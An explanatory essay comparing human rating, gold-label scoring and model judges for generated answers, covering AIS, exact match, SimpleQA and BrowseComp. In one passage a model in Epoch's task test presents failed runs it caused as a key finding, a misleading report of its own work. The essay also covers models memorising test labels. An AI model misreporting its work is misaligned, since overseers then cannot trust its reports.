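# Human evaluation and gold-label scoring of generated answers: what each requires and when each works

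## Three ways to score an answer that nobody wrote in advance

A language model that answers questions composes its replies instead of picking them from a fixed list. To evaluate it, a person or a program has to decide whether each reply in a test is right. People can do this by looking at the evidence. A program can compare the reply with correct answers that people collected beforehand, known as gold labels. A second model can also judge the reply, once researchers have checked its verdicts against those of human raters. Organised evaluations of question answering began in 1999 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, and researchers still disagree about which method to trust.

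Even an ordinary question can have more than one correct answer. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), a Google Research study, starts with the question "what is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" The system in its example listed six series, *Daredevil*, *Jessica Jones*, *Luke Cage*, *Iron Fist*, *The Defenders* and *The Punisher*, in the order they first appeared, and returned a Wikipedia paragraph as evidence. TheWrap's *How to Watch the Netflix Marvel Shows in Order* gives the same list, then a second one that follows the order of events in the story. The second list has thirteen entries, one per season, so *Daredevil* appears three times. Both lists are correct, and the second also answers the question by release date, because Netflix released the seasons in that same order. Someone could also add years, write "Marvel's Daredevil", or leave out *The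 Defenders* because it is a miniseries, an omission that some raters would accept and others would not.

### How many outputs would be right

In the task Bohnet and colleagues define, a system *g* takes a question *x* and returns a pair, *g*(*x*) = (*a*, *c*), where *a* is a text answer and *c* is a passage from a fixed set *C*. The passage is called the answer's attribution. In their experiments, *C* contains the paragraphs of Wikipedia as it stood in October 2021. Raters read the question, answer and passage and judge, under guidelines known as AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources), whether they can understand the answer and whether the passage fully supports it. The system's score is the share of questions on which most raters say yes to both.

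For many questions the set of correct pairs is large. Several passages may support the same answer, and several different answers may each have a supporting passage, because one answer has many wordings, people hold different opinions, or the question has more than one reading. The number of pairs multiplies as a result. Suppose an evaluator would accept eight wordings of the six-series list and four of the thirteen-season list, and Wikipedia has five paragraphs that support the short list and three that support the long one. The question then has 8 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 52 correct pairs.

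A gold file with one pair would then hold only one of the 52 correct outputs. That one label may still match most of the correct outputs systems produce, since systems do not draw from the 52 at random. This could happen if nearly all of them give the short list and cite the same obvious paragraph. The share of these correct outputs that the labels match, called their coverage, is what matters for scoring. Coverage depends on the systems under test as well as on the question, so a label set that works well for one generation of systems could work badly for the next.

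Existing collections fall short of this standard. Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, has one supporting paragraph per question. The builders of KILT, a later benchmark, paid crowd workers to mark more, which raised the average to 1.57 passages for each question and answer, according to Bohnet and colleagues. Newer test sets still have gaps. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) reports that some of the model's apparent errors seemed to be right answers missing from the gold set, while some gold answers had no proper evidence behind them. The researchers went through the whole set by hand, sorted answers into match, no match and debatable, and dropped the debatable ones before computing any score.

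### Searching, collecting, or reading

Suppose a system returns only the string *a*, with no passage. The evaluator then has two ways of dealing with an answer that nobody has seen before. Raters can take it to a search engine and look for evidence, which is slow and which Bohnet and colleagues think "may be intractable". Or the evaluator can collect one or more gold labels *yᵢ* for every test question *xᵢ* in advance and compute an error

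(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*g*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *n* is the number of questions and *L* compares two strings. The plainest comparison is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a gold answer after some light clean-up.

Researchers have to pay human raters again for every new system, but they pay for labels only once and can reuse them to score any number of systems. However, labels with poor coverage make systems look worse than they are, and researchers can't tell how much worse without running the large human evaluation that the labels were supposed to replace.

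Much of the practical appeal of attribution is that the system supplies a passage, so raters can read instead of search. They still have to make some subjective judgements. In the Marvel example, the Wikipedia paragraph gives only years, and two of the six series start in 2015 and three in 2017. The years alone don't settle the order, so a rater has to assume that the paragraph lists the series in order of release. Most people would assume this, but a strict reader of "fully supported" might hesitate.

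Collecting gold pairs (*a*, *c*) might let an evaluator score answers cheaply and still assess attribution. Bohnet and colleagues call it "unclear" whether such a collection could cover enough of the output space, though they suggest that their own ratings could serve as a store of pairs that need no further checking. They add that anyone who tries will have to correlate the resulting scores with human ratings to find out how well the labels work. This requirement is harder to dismiss than the doubt about coverage, because even a very good label set doesn't show which correct answers it lacks. But it makes human ratings the standard for judging labels, so any systematic error in the ratings will count against labels that avoid it.

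### True, supported, complete

So far "right" has meant several things: that the answer is true, that its source supports it, and that it is complete and useful to the person who asked.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AIS, defines support exactly. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The hearer has to subtract to get his age, since the number 25 appears in the passage only as a day of the month. The paper deliberately leaves open whether *P* is correct and assigns the quality of the source to a separate measure.

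An answer can therefore be supported but false, or true but unsupported. A fan page that puts *Iron Fist* before *Luke Cage* would fully support a false answer about release order. The correct order with a citation to a paragraph about who plays Daredevil is true but unsupported. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) distinguish this failure from factual error in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*. A list that stops at *The Defenders* is in the correct order and has a passage to support it, but it omits *The Punisher*.

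Recent systems often give plausible citations that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports from 14 models. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, and all the frontier models scored above 80% on whether the cited page was relevant. But scores for whether the page supported the claim ranged from 24% for the weakest model to 77% for the best. This measure is called "Fact Check", though it doesn't test whether the page itself is accurate.

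Completeness needs its own test because checking claims one at a time cannot detect a missing claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a report can score high on factuality by avoiding its hardest assertions. TREC's organisers therefore score completeness and support separately. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. For the 2025 track on this task, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues scored the presence of essential facts in one exercise and the support for each sentence in another (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026). A sister track on multilingual reports did the same, and its citation phase alone required 25,032 judgements (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

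Usefulness is defined even more loosely. The survey *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) lists relevance, clarity and even originality among the qualities raters may score, often on a five-point scale, whereas a factual question would get a yes or no.

Labels exist for most of these targets, but each target needs a different kind. A stored answer string helps check truth, a stored pair of answer and passage helps check support, and a list of required facts helps check completeness. People can argue for a long time about whether "gold labels work" if they have different kinds in mind.

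### Measuring agreement

Much of the evidence for and against each method consists of measures of how well two sets of verdicts agree. To illustrate these measures, suppose people and a program each judge four systems' answers to five questions, scoring 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each cell shows the people's verdict first, then the program's.

| System | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | People's average | Program's average |
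|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The verdicts match in 12 of the 20 cells, so percentage agreement is 60%. That is less than it seems. People and program each give a 1 to half of the answers, and two coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

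κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance from how often each side uses each label. Here κ = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck.

Kappa can be low even when evaluators usually agree, if one label dominates. For *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of questions about World Bank reports, three evaluators checked 200 gold answers against the source documents. They agreed in 88% of pairwise comparisons, and 92% of all their labels were "correct". Evaluators who assigned "correct" at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time, so kappa would be roughly 0.2, the same as in the invented table. *AfriEconQA* instead reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, at 0.88. Both figures are valid, but a kappa or a percentage means little without knowing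 how common each label was.

Often the evaluator cares less about single answers than about which system is better, and the natural comparison is then between the two columns of averages. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a rising straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and for these four systems it is 0.8. Constant offsets don't affect it, so a program that scored every system 20 points too low would still get a 1. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the number of system pairs that both methods rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. The human and automatic rankings differ only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) prefers tau because researchers mostly use automatic scores to argue that one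 system beats another, which is a claim about order.

Correlating averages in this way measures agreement at the system level. Item-level agreement compares the scores of individual answers. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines it, for summaries, as the correlation across systems, computed separately for each input and then averaged over the inputs. In the table, the Pearson correlation is 0 for each of the first four questions and 1 for the fifth, so the item-level correlation is 0.2, while the same verdicts give 0.8 at the system level. The program made eight errors, four in each direction, and averaging cancelled most of them.

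Real evaluations show the same pattern. Bohnet and colleagues found a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.96 between human ratings and AutoAIS, a trained model that judges support. The correlation was much lower and varied more when they compared verdicts question by question within a single system. Upadhyay and colleagues likewise found that automatic and human scores correlated closely for whole systems but only loosely for individual queries. Automatic scores may therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems, but not for filtering out bad answers one by one.

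Supporters of human rating argue that only people can judge an answer nobody foresaw, and that attribution makes the work manageable. Supporters of gold labels argue that once someone has carefully collected the correct answers, they can be used to score every later system in the same way and with little extra work. Supporters of automatic judges argue that a model can take over most of the rating once its ratings have matched people's on a sample. They disagree about whether labels can cover enough of the correct answers, whether raters judge evidence accurately, what agreement with human ratings proves, and how many human ratings an evaluation needs.

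## The case for human raters

People ask questions to find something out, and supporters of human rating think people should therefore decide whether an answer is good. Their practical argument is that a rater can recognise a correct answer nobody thought of beforehand. Bohnet and colleagues give an example from Natural Questions, a question about where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from. The gold answers are "England", "East India Company" and "the East India Company". A system answered "China" and returned a paragraph about the British East India Company selling tea from China in the American colonies. The answer scored 0 on exact match, but raters who read the paragraph accepted it. Labels can also go out of date. Another system answered that Clemson, a university football team, last won the national championship in 2018, and was marked wrong because the label was still 2016.

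Human raters can judge answers to questions that have no list of correct answers. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tested GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers a question and quotes a web page as evidence. Some of their questions came from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and these have no trusted gold answers with evidence attached. One person asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with almost exactly that sentence. Without a gold answer to compare it to, raters decided that the quotation supported the reply but that the reply wasn't a reasonable answer.

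Supporters can also appeal to Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support, which depends on what an ordinary hearer would affirm. Under that definition, a person who reads the passage and the answer and gives a verdict measures support directly, while a gold label or an automatic judge can only predict that verdict. This is one reason critics call automatic judging circular. But the ordinary hearer is an idealisation, as Rashkin and colleagues admit, and real raters differ in what they know. Suppose a passage gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim, a rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions.

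### Searching for evidence or checking a source

Suppose a rater sees only the question about the tea and the answer "China". The rater has to choose search terms, open some pages, decide which ones to trust, and look for a statement that confirms the answer or rules it out. One good page may be enough to confirm it. Rejecting an answer is harder, because a rater who finds nothing can't tell whether the answer is wrong or the search was poor. Someone also has to decide how long raters should keep looking. Two raters may disagree only because they found different pages.

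If the system returns a passage with its answer, every rater reads the same text and is done after reading it. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite quote exact words instead of linking to a whole page to make checking faster. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, experienced raters took 73 seconds on average to judge a conversational reply against its source.

Raters who work this way don't check whether the source is right. Menick and colleagues measured how much this can matter with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false but popular answers. When raters saw each of GopherCite's answers with its quotation, they judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without the quotations, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite had answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.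 Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it had answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims weren't literally true but considered them supported anyway.

The gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions, which aren't designed to mislead. But some true answers are harder to support with a quotation than false ones. Hardly anyone publishes a page denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a system giving the true answer has little to quote. Many articles do debunk the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite found one and answered that question correctly. Menick and colleagues give another example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which a system could support from documents only by listing every president's occupations. They also point out that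 a system could quote one study and leave out several others that failed to replicate it. A rater who reads only the quotation can't notice the omission, but one who searches might find the failed replications.

Bohnet and colleagues accept this limit on purpose. They think judging whether a claim is factual is very hard for all but the simplest claims, and that users who can see the source can decide for themselves whether to trust it. This division of labour is reasonable if users look at the source, but a high support score gives those who don't little reason to believe the answer.

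To measure truth, Menick and colleagues showed their raters the correct and incorrect answers that come with TruthfulQA, so that the raters wouldn't have to do outside research. Their human evaluation of truth therefore relied on gold labels. The raters could still recognise a listed answer in different words, but they had only their own knowledge to judge by when an answer matched nothing on either list.

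### The AIS protocol

Raters who follow the AIS guidelines judge each reply in two steps. They first see the reply and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the source, and say whether all the information in the reply is clear to them. If it isn't, the rating ends there. Otherwise, they see the source and say whether it fully supports everything in the reply. To decide, they put "according to the article" in front of the reply and consider whether the result is accurate. Under the guidelines, they should answer no if the reply is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context or changes even a small detail.

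Rashkin and colleagues hide the source from raters at first because people are used to helping each other out in conversation. Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "it was 25". A rater who can see Harrison's biography will probably work out what this means and forgive the wording, while one who can't is more likely to notice that the reply is unclear. Rashkin and colleagues found that raters judged clarity strictly enough only when they couldn't see the source.

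Both judgements are yes or no and apply to the whole reply. This keeps the task simple, but a summary with one wrong date gets the same score as one that is entirely made up.

GopherCite raters were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. This guards against some false answers, but it makes the verdict depend on what each rater knows, so the same answer and quotation could pass with one rater and fail with another. AIS raters, by contrast, are supposed to judge only what follows from the source.

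Raters need a good deal of training to apply the guidelines well. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, all native speakers of Indian English and none with a background in linguistics. The raters began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and wrote down a reason for every rating. The researchers looked for common mistakes in these reasons and rewrote the instructions. Later they checked some of the ratings for persistent errors, ruled on difficult cases the raters had collected, and added recurring cases to the guidelines. The team then audited a sample of its own work. This process makes the raters more consistent but less like the ordinary hearer in the definition, since they are applying rules the researchers worked out with them.

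Five people rate each reply, and the majority decides. To see what this can achieve, suppose that each rater gets an item wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least three of the five are, which happens with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If five raters make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time when each rater is wrong 10% of the time, and 5.8% of the time when each is wrong 20% of the time. However, raters with the same training may well make the same mistake on an ambiguous sentence, and then five votes are not much better than one.

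### How well the raters agreed

Rashkin and colleagues tried the protocol on four datasets. In QReCC, a system answers a series of questions in a conversation, and in Wizard of Wikipedia, it chats about a topic. In the third dataset, it summarises news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and in ToTTo, it describes highlighted cells in a table. Raters judged 200 outputs from each system and 200 reference texts from each dataset.

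The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle any number of raters. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. The table also shows how often two raters of the same item gave the same verdict.

| Dataset | Clear: same verdict | Clear: α | Supported: same verdict | Supported: α |
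|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| ToTTo | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

Agreement on support, the main judgement, is fairly high for all four datasets. It is lowest for news summaries, where raters have the most to read. Agreement on clarity varies more. For Wizard of Wikipedia, pairs of raters agreed 93% of the time but alpha is only 0.60, probably because nearly all the replies were clear, which made chance agreement high. For news summaries, even the percentage agreement is low.

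A control in the study suggests that the raters were measuring support, which their agreement alone doesn't show. Rashkin and colleagues trained two sizes of a model to answer QReCC questions, one version of each with the source document and one without. Raters judged 88% and 87% of the clear replies to be supported when the models had the document, and 25% and 22% when they didn't.

The reference texts scored surprisingly low. Raters found support for only 54% of the clear reference summaries of news articles, against 87% to 99% for the three systems. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the references scored 16% and the best system 92%. The reference summaries began as highlights that journalists had attached to their articles, and presumably nobody had checked that each detail also appeared in the article. An evaluator who treated these texts as models of well-supported output would have penalised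 systems for keeping closer to the source. This is good evidence for human rating, but only in comparison with labels that people made for another purpose.

Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples from each of QReCC and the news summaries, first separately and then together until they agreed. The trained raters agreed with these expert ratings less than they agreed with each other. On support, alpha between raters and experts was 0.54 for QReCC and 0.61 for the summaries. On whether the summaries were clear, it was −0.04, no better than chance. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording, and the raters tended to be more lenient than the experts. For example, one system said that John Mayer had founded a charity. In the passage it cited, the sentence about the founding has only "mayer", though the next sentence mentions "john mayer items" that the charity auctions. The raters accepted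 the claim as supported, but the experts did not, apparently because the passage might be about a different Mayer.

A very strict reader might side with the experts about Mayer, but an ordinary listener would probably agree with the raters. Either way, the raters tended to differ from the experts in the same direction, and a majority vote can't correct a tendency that most of the voters share. Their leniency does less harm to comparisons between systems, as long as they are equally lenient with all of them.

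### Which answers count towards the score

Bohnet and colleagues used the same two AIS judgements on a larger scale. They drew 1,000 questions at random from Natural Questions, trained raters through rounds of practice and feedback, and had five of them judge each answer and passage. Each system's score is based on 5,000 verdicts and has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Outputs that raters found unclear stayed in the denominator, so the score covers all 1,000 questions.

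This choice of denominator can change the result a lot. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, the support score covers only the replies that most raters found clear. On QReCC, a small model scored 82.6% without any training for the task and 87.9% after training. But raters found only 43% of its replies clear before training, compared with 99% after. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all replies that were both clear and supported, which is about 36% before training and 87% after. Rashkin and colleagues report the clarity scores next to the support scores, so readers can calculate this share themselves.

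The human evaluation of GopherCite is harder to reconstruct. Menick and colleagues started with 307 questions from Natural Questions that didn't overlap with the training data. They showed every answer to three raters, who could skip any item. To compare the systems fairly, they kept only the 115 questions for which every system had a rated answer. Raters found 80.0% of the best GopherCite version's answers to these questions plausible and supported, with a 90% confidence interval of ±6.1 points.

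The interval reflects only the random sampling of questions, not the loss of the 192 that dropped out. Of the 115 answers, 92 passed. The score on the full set would be 30% (92 / 307) if every answer to the missing questions had failed, and 93% if every one had passed. The true score is surely well inside this range, but the published figures don't show where. Bohnet and colleagues therefore call the 80% hard to interpret, and complain that the paper gives little information about why raters skipped items.

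Even a little skipping can remove this many questions. The results list eleven systems and baselines for this test. If each were missing ratings on a random 8.5% of the questions, about 38% of the questions (0.915¹¹) would have a full set of ratings, close to the 37% that remained. The 115 would be a fair sample, and the 80% about right, if raters skipped at random, but they probably don't. If they tended to skip confusing questions, or answers they found hard to check, the remaining questions are easier than the full set and the score is too high.

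The comparison between systems is more reliable, because they all answered the same 115 questions. Of the gold answers from Natural Questions, each with its gold paragraph as evidence, 96 (83.5%) passed, four more than for GopherCite. The ranking might still have been different on the questions that dropped out.

An evaluation can let raters set items aside without causing this problem. AIS raters may flag an item, but only for listed reasons, such as corrupted text or a source that takes expert knowledge to understand. For the two datasets where flags made a difference, Rashkin and colleagues report the flagged share for every system, and it never exceeded 8.5%.

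### Grading work without an answer key

Human grading is also useful when systems produce something much longer than an answer. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested whether six models could do its employees' work by giving them 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored the results against the rubric it would use for an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models each met 65% of the requirements on average. They still count these tasks as failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one if an employee had handed it in.

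Some of the errors would have been hard to anticipate. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who knows how such experiments go wrong can spot this mistake, but a list of expected errors would be unlikely to include it. Epoch writes its rubric in advance, as other evaluators do with gold labels, but the rubric lists what good work has to achieve, and a person decides whether a given piece of work achieves it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more effort than most standard benchmarks.

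In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A buyer who looked only at the index couldn't have told that even its top-ranked models fall short of this standard. But human grading may not be the only reason the shortfall showed up, because the tasks were different too. Most benchmarks consist of problems that a program can mark easily, while Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and use judgement. To separate the effect of the grading from the effect of the tasks, someone would have to grade the same work both by hand and automatically.

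## The case for gold labels

Supporters of gold labels value their consistency as well as their low cost. A program gives the same answer the same mark every time, so two laboratories can compare results without having been in contact, even if they worked years apart. If they used human raters, they would first have to show that both groups of raters were equally strict.

Supporters also respond to the coverage problem by noting that evaluators choose the questions. "What is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" makes a poor test item because so many outputs are correct. "Which of Netflix's Marvel series came out second?" has one correct answer, *Jessica Jones*, and there are few ways to write it. On this view, a test doesn't need every kind of question people ask, as long as it separates better systems from worse ones.

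### Comparing two strings

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it matches a gold answer and 0 if it doesn't. A program first cleans up both answers, usually in the same way as the script that Stanford researchers released with SQuAD, a 2016 reading test. That script puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduces any run of spaces to one.

Two of the three gold answers to the Boston Tea Party question, "East India Company" and "the East India Company", become the same string after clean-up, so one of them is redundant. Suppose a system answers "The British East India Company." Clean-up turns this into "british east india company", which matches none of the labels, so the exact match score is 0.

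Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the label, recall *R* is the share of the label's words that also occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The answer has four words and the label "east india company" has three, all of which occur in the answer. So *P* = 3/4, *R* = 1 and F1 = 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86. Against the remaining label, "england", F1 is 0. The program keeps the highest F1 over all the gold answers, here 0.86, and does the same for exact match. It then averages both scores over the test questions.

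| Answer | After clean-up | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The East India Company. | east india company | 1 | 1 |
| The British East India Company. | british east india company | 0 | 0.86 |
| The tea came from the East India Company. | tea came from east india company | 0 | 0.67 |
| West India Company | west india company | 0 | 0.67 |
| China | china | 0 | 0 |

The West India Company was a Dutch firm that had nothing to do with the tea, but naming it gets the same score as a full sentence with the right answer. This matters less when answers are very short, as in SearchQA, a dataset based on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where they average one or two words. Srivastava and Memon found exact match and F1 to be the most common metrics for short-answer datasets, and researchers still use them. *CAFE* (2026), for example, reports that training raised a small model's exact match from 4.4%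 to 7.7% and its F1 from 6.8% to 10.6% on a difficult search test. But current systems tend to answer in sentences, so many newer tests use a language model to compare the answer with the gold label. This handles differences in wording, but the model can make mistakes.

### Writing a question with one answer

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI, shows how careful wording can limit a question to one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for the AI trainers who wrote the questions. Each question had to specify the kind of answer required. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has at least two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so a trainer had to ask which city or which company. For the same reason, trainers wrote "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

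The answer also had to stay the same over time. Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* may change from one season to the next, so a question about the partner had to specify the season. Trainers weren't allowed to simply add "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the questions contrived.

Trainers linked to a page that supported each answer. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed, or if the second trainer thought it had several answers or an answer that might change. OpenAI also required sources from at least two different websites.

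Evaluators can apply the same idea to existing questions. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, started with questions that each had a list of correct answers. They picked one answer at random and had GPT-5 rewrite the question so that only this answer remained correct. People then checked each new question with a Google search, corrected some and rejected those that were hard to convert. For example, a question about the two main factions in the English Civil War could become one about the faction that fought for the king. Goloburda and colleagues also wrote versions that accept any item on the list, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Gold labels can score these too if the list is complete.

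To estimate how many faulty questions remained in SimpleQA, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of them. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong, and Wei and colleagues reviewed them all. They found that 15 were actually correct, 13 were the trainer's own mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question also asked for the month, and 28 were due to faults in the questions. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, but it had appeared there in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

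This method finds only faults that lead the third trainer to a different answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and if it is wrong about something, all three trainers may have copied the mistake. Even so, an error rate of 3%, or somewhat more, matters little when systems score 40% or 50%, but much more near the top of the scale, where a perfect system might get only 97%.

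### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Most of the questions they removed weren't wrong. The researchers kept only one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, since trainers had written 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They dropped another 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted AI companies' use of their sites, and then balanced the topics and answer types.

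Haas and colleagues checked the remaining 1,218 questions for conflicts between sources, using the original links and several models with web search. They corrected some answers and removed 145 questions, about 12%, as ambiguous or contradictory. That is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate, but the two figures are compatible because, when choosing between similar questions earlier, Haas and colleagues had preferred ones that three leading models all got wrong. A faulty label makes every model look wrong, so this preference will have raised the share of faulty labels. OpenAI's trainers had done something similar on a smaller scale, keeping a question only if at least one of four model answers was incorrect.

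Haas and colleagues also changed how the test treats numbers. The original grader required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. It therefore rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, because the label was 8,282. The new label accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still have to be exact, while medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1% and very large ones about 5%. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. GPT-5 and o3, in second and third place in the final results, are only 0.4 points apart, so changing how labels are written can shift a score by more than the difference between two systems.

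Cleaning had made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues removed 73 more questions that all the leading models answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell back to 55.6%. That was the best score among the 13 models they tested in September 2025. The absolute score means little because it depends on how many easy questions the evaluators chose to remove. All 13 models worked without tools. Models with web search scored almost perfectly, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model remembers.

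### Guessing and declining to answer

SimpleQA has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Suppose that a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions it answered correctly, *c*/*n*, with the share of its attempts that were correct, *c*/*a*, by taking their harmonic mean,

*F* = 2*c* / (*n* + *a*).

If the model attempts one more question and has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score becomes 2(*c* + *p*) / (*n* + *a* + 1), which exceeds *F* whenever *p* exceeds *F*/2. A model that scores 50% therefore gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 25%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the score can reward guessing, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead. If each wrong answer loses nine points, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above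 zero.

Models also differ in how willing they are to guess, and gold labels can't correct for that. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI reports that in its own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch began telling every model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that it should give its best guess. The average share of questions declined fell from 15% to less than 1%, and Epoch retired all the scores it had measured without the instruction. Scores from different years are therefore comparable only if evaluators keep both the prompt and the labels the same.

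Published labels can also end up in training data. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. A model that has memorised the answers to a test can score well on it even if it does poorly on other questions.

### Hard to find, easy to check

A model with web search can look up most simple facts, so OpenAI needed harder questions that were still easy to score. In 2025 it released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 such questions. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), trainers started with a fact and wrote a question that made it hard to find, usually by combining several characteristics that each apply to many people or things.

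Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in a port town, trained as a pharmacist, published two novels in the 1930s and had a brother in parliament. Finding the name may require going through hundreds of biographies, but someone who already has it can check all four clues in a few minutes. Trainers made sure that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches, and that OpenAI's models at the time, including an early version of its Deep Research agent, couldn't find it.

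A trainer who works backwards in this way knows that the answer fits the clues, but not whether other answers fit too. If a system finds another novelist who matches all four clues, it gets no credit.

When BrowseComp came out, Deep Research solved about half of the questions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the new model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists a slightly higher score, 92.2%, for GPT-5.6 Sol working as four parallel agents. The test is no longer hard for the best systems, and it can't rank them reliably. With 1,266 questions, a score of about 91% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the order of the three single models may be due to chance.

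The set-up also affects the score. Steel.dev lists one Qwen model at 78.6%, but notes a score of 69.0% with a different method of managing the material the model has already read. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, warns that its BrowseComp scores aren't strictly comparable because the software around each model differs.

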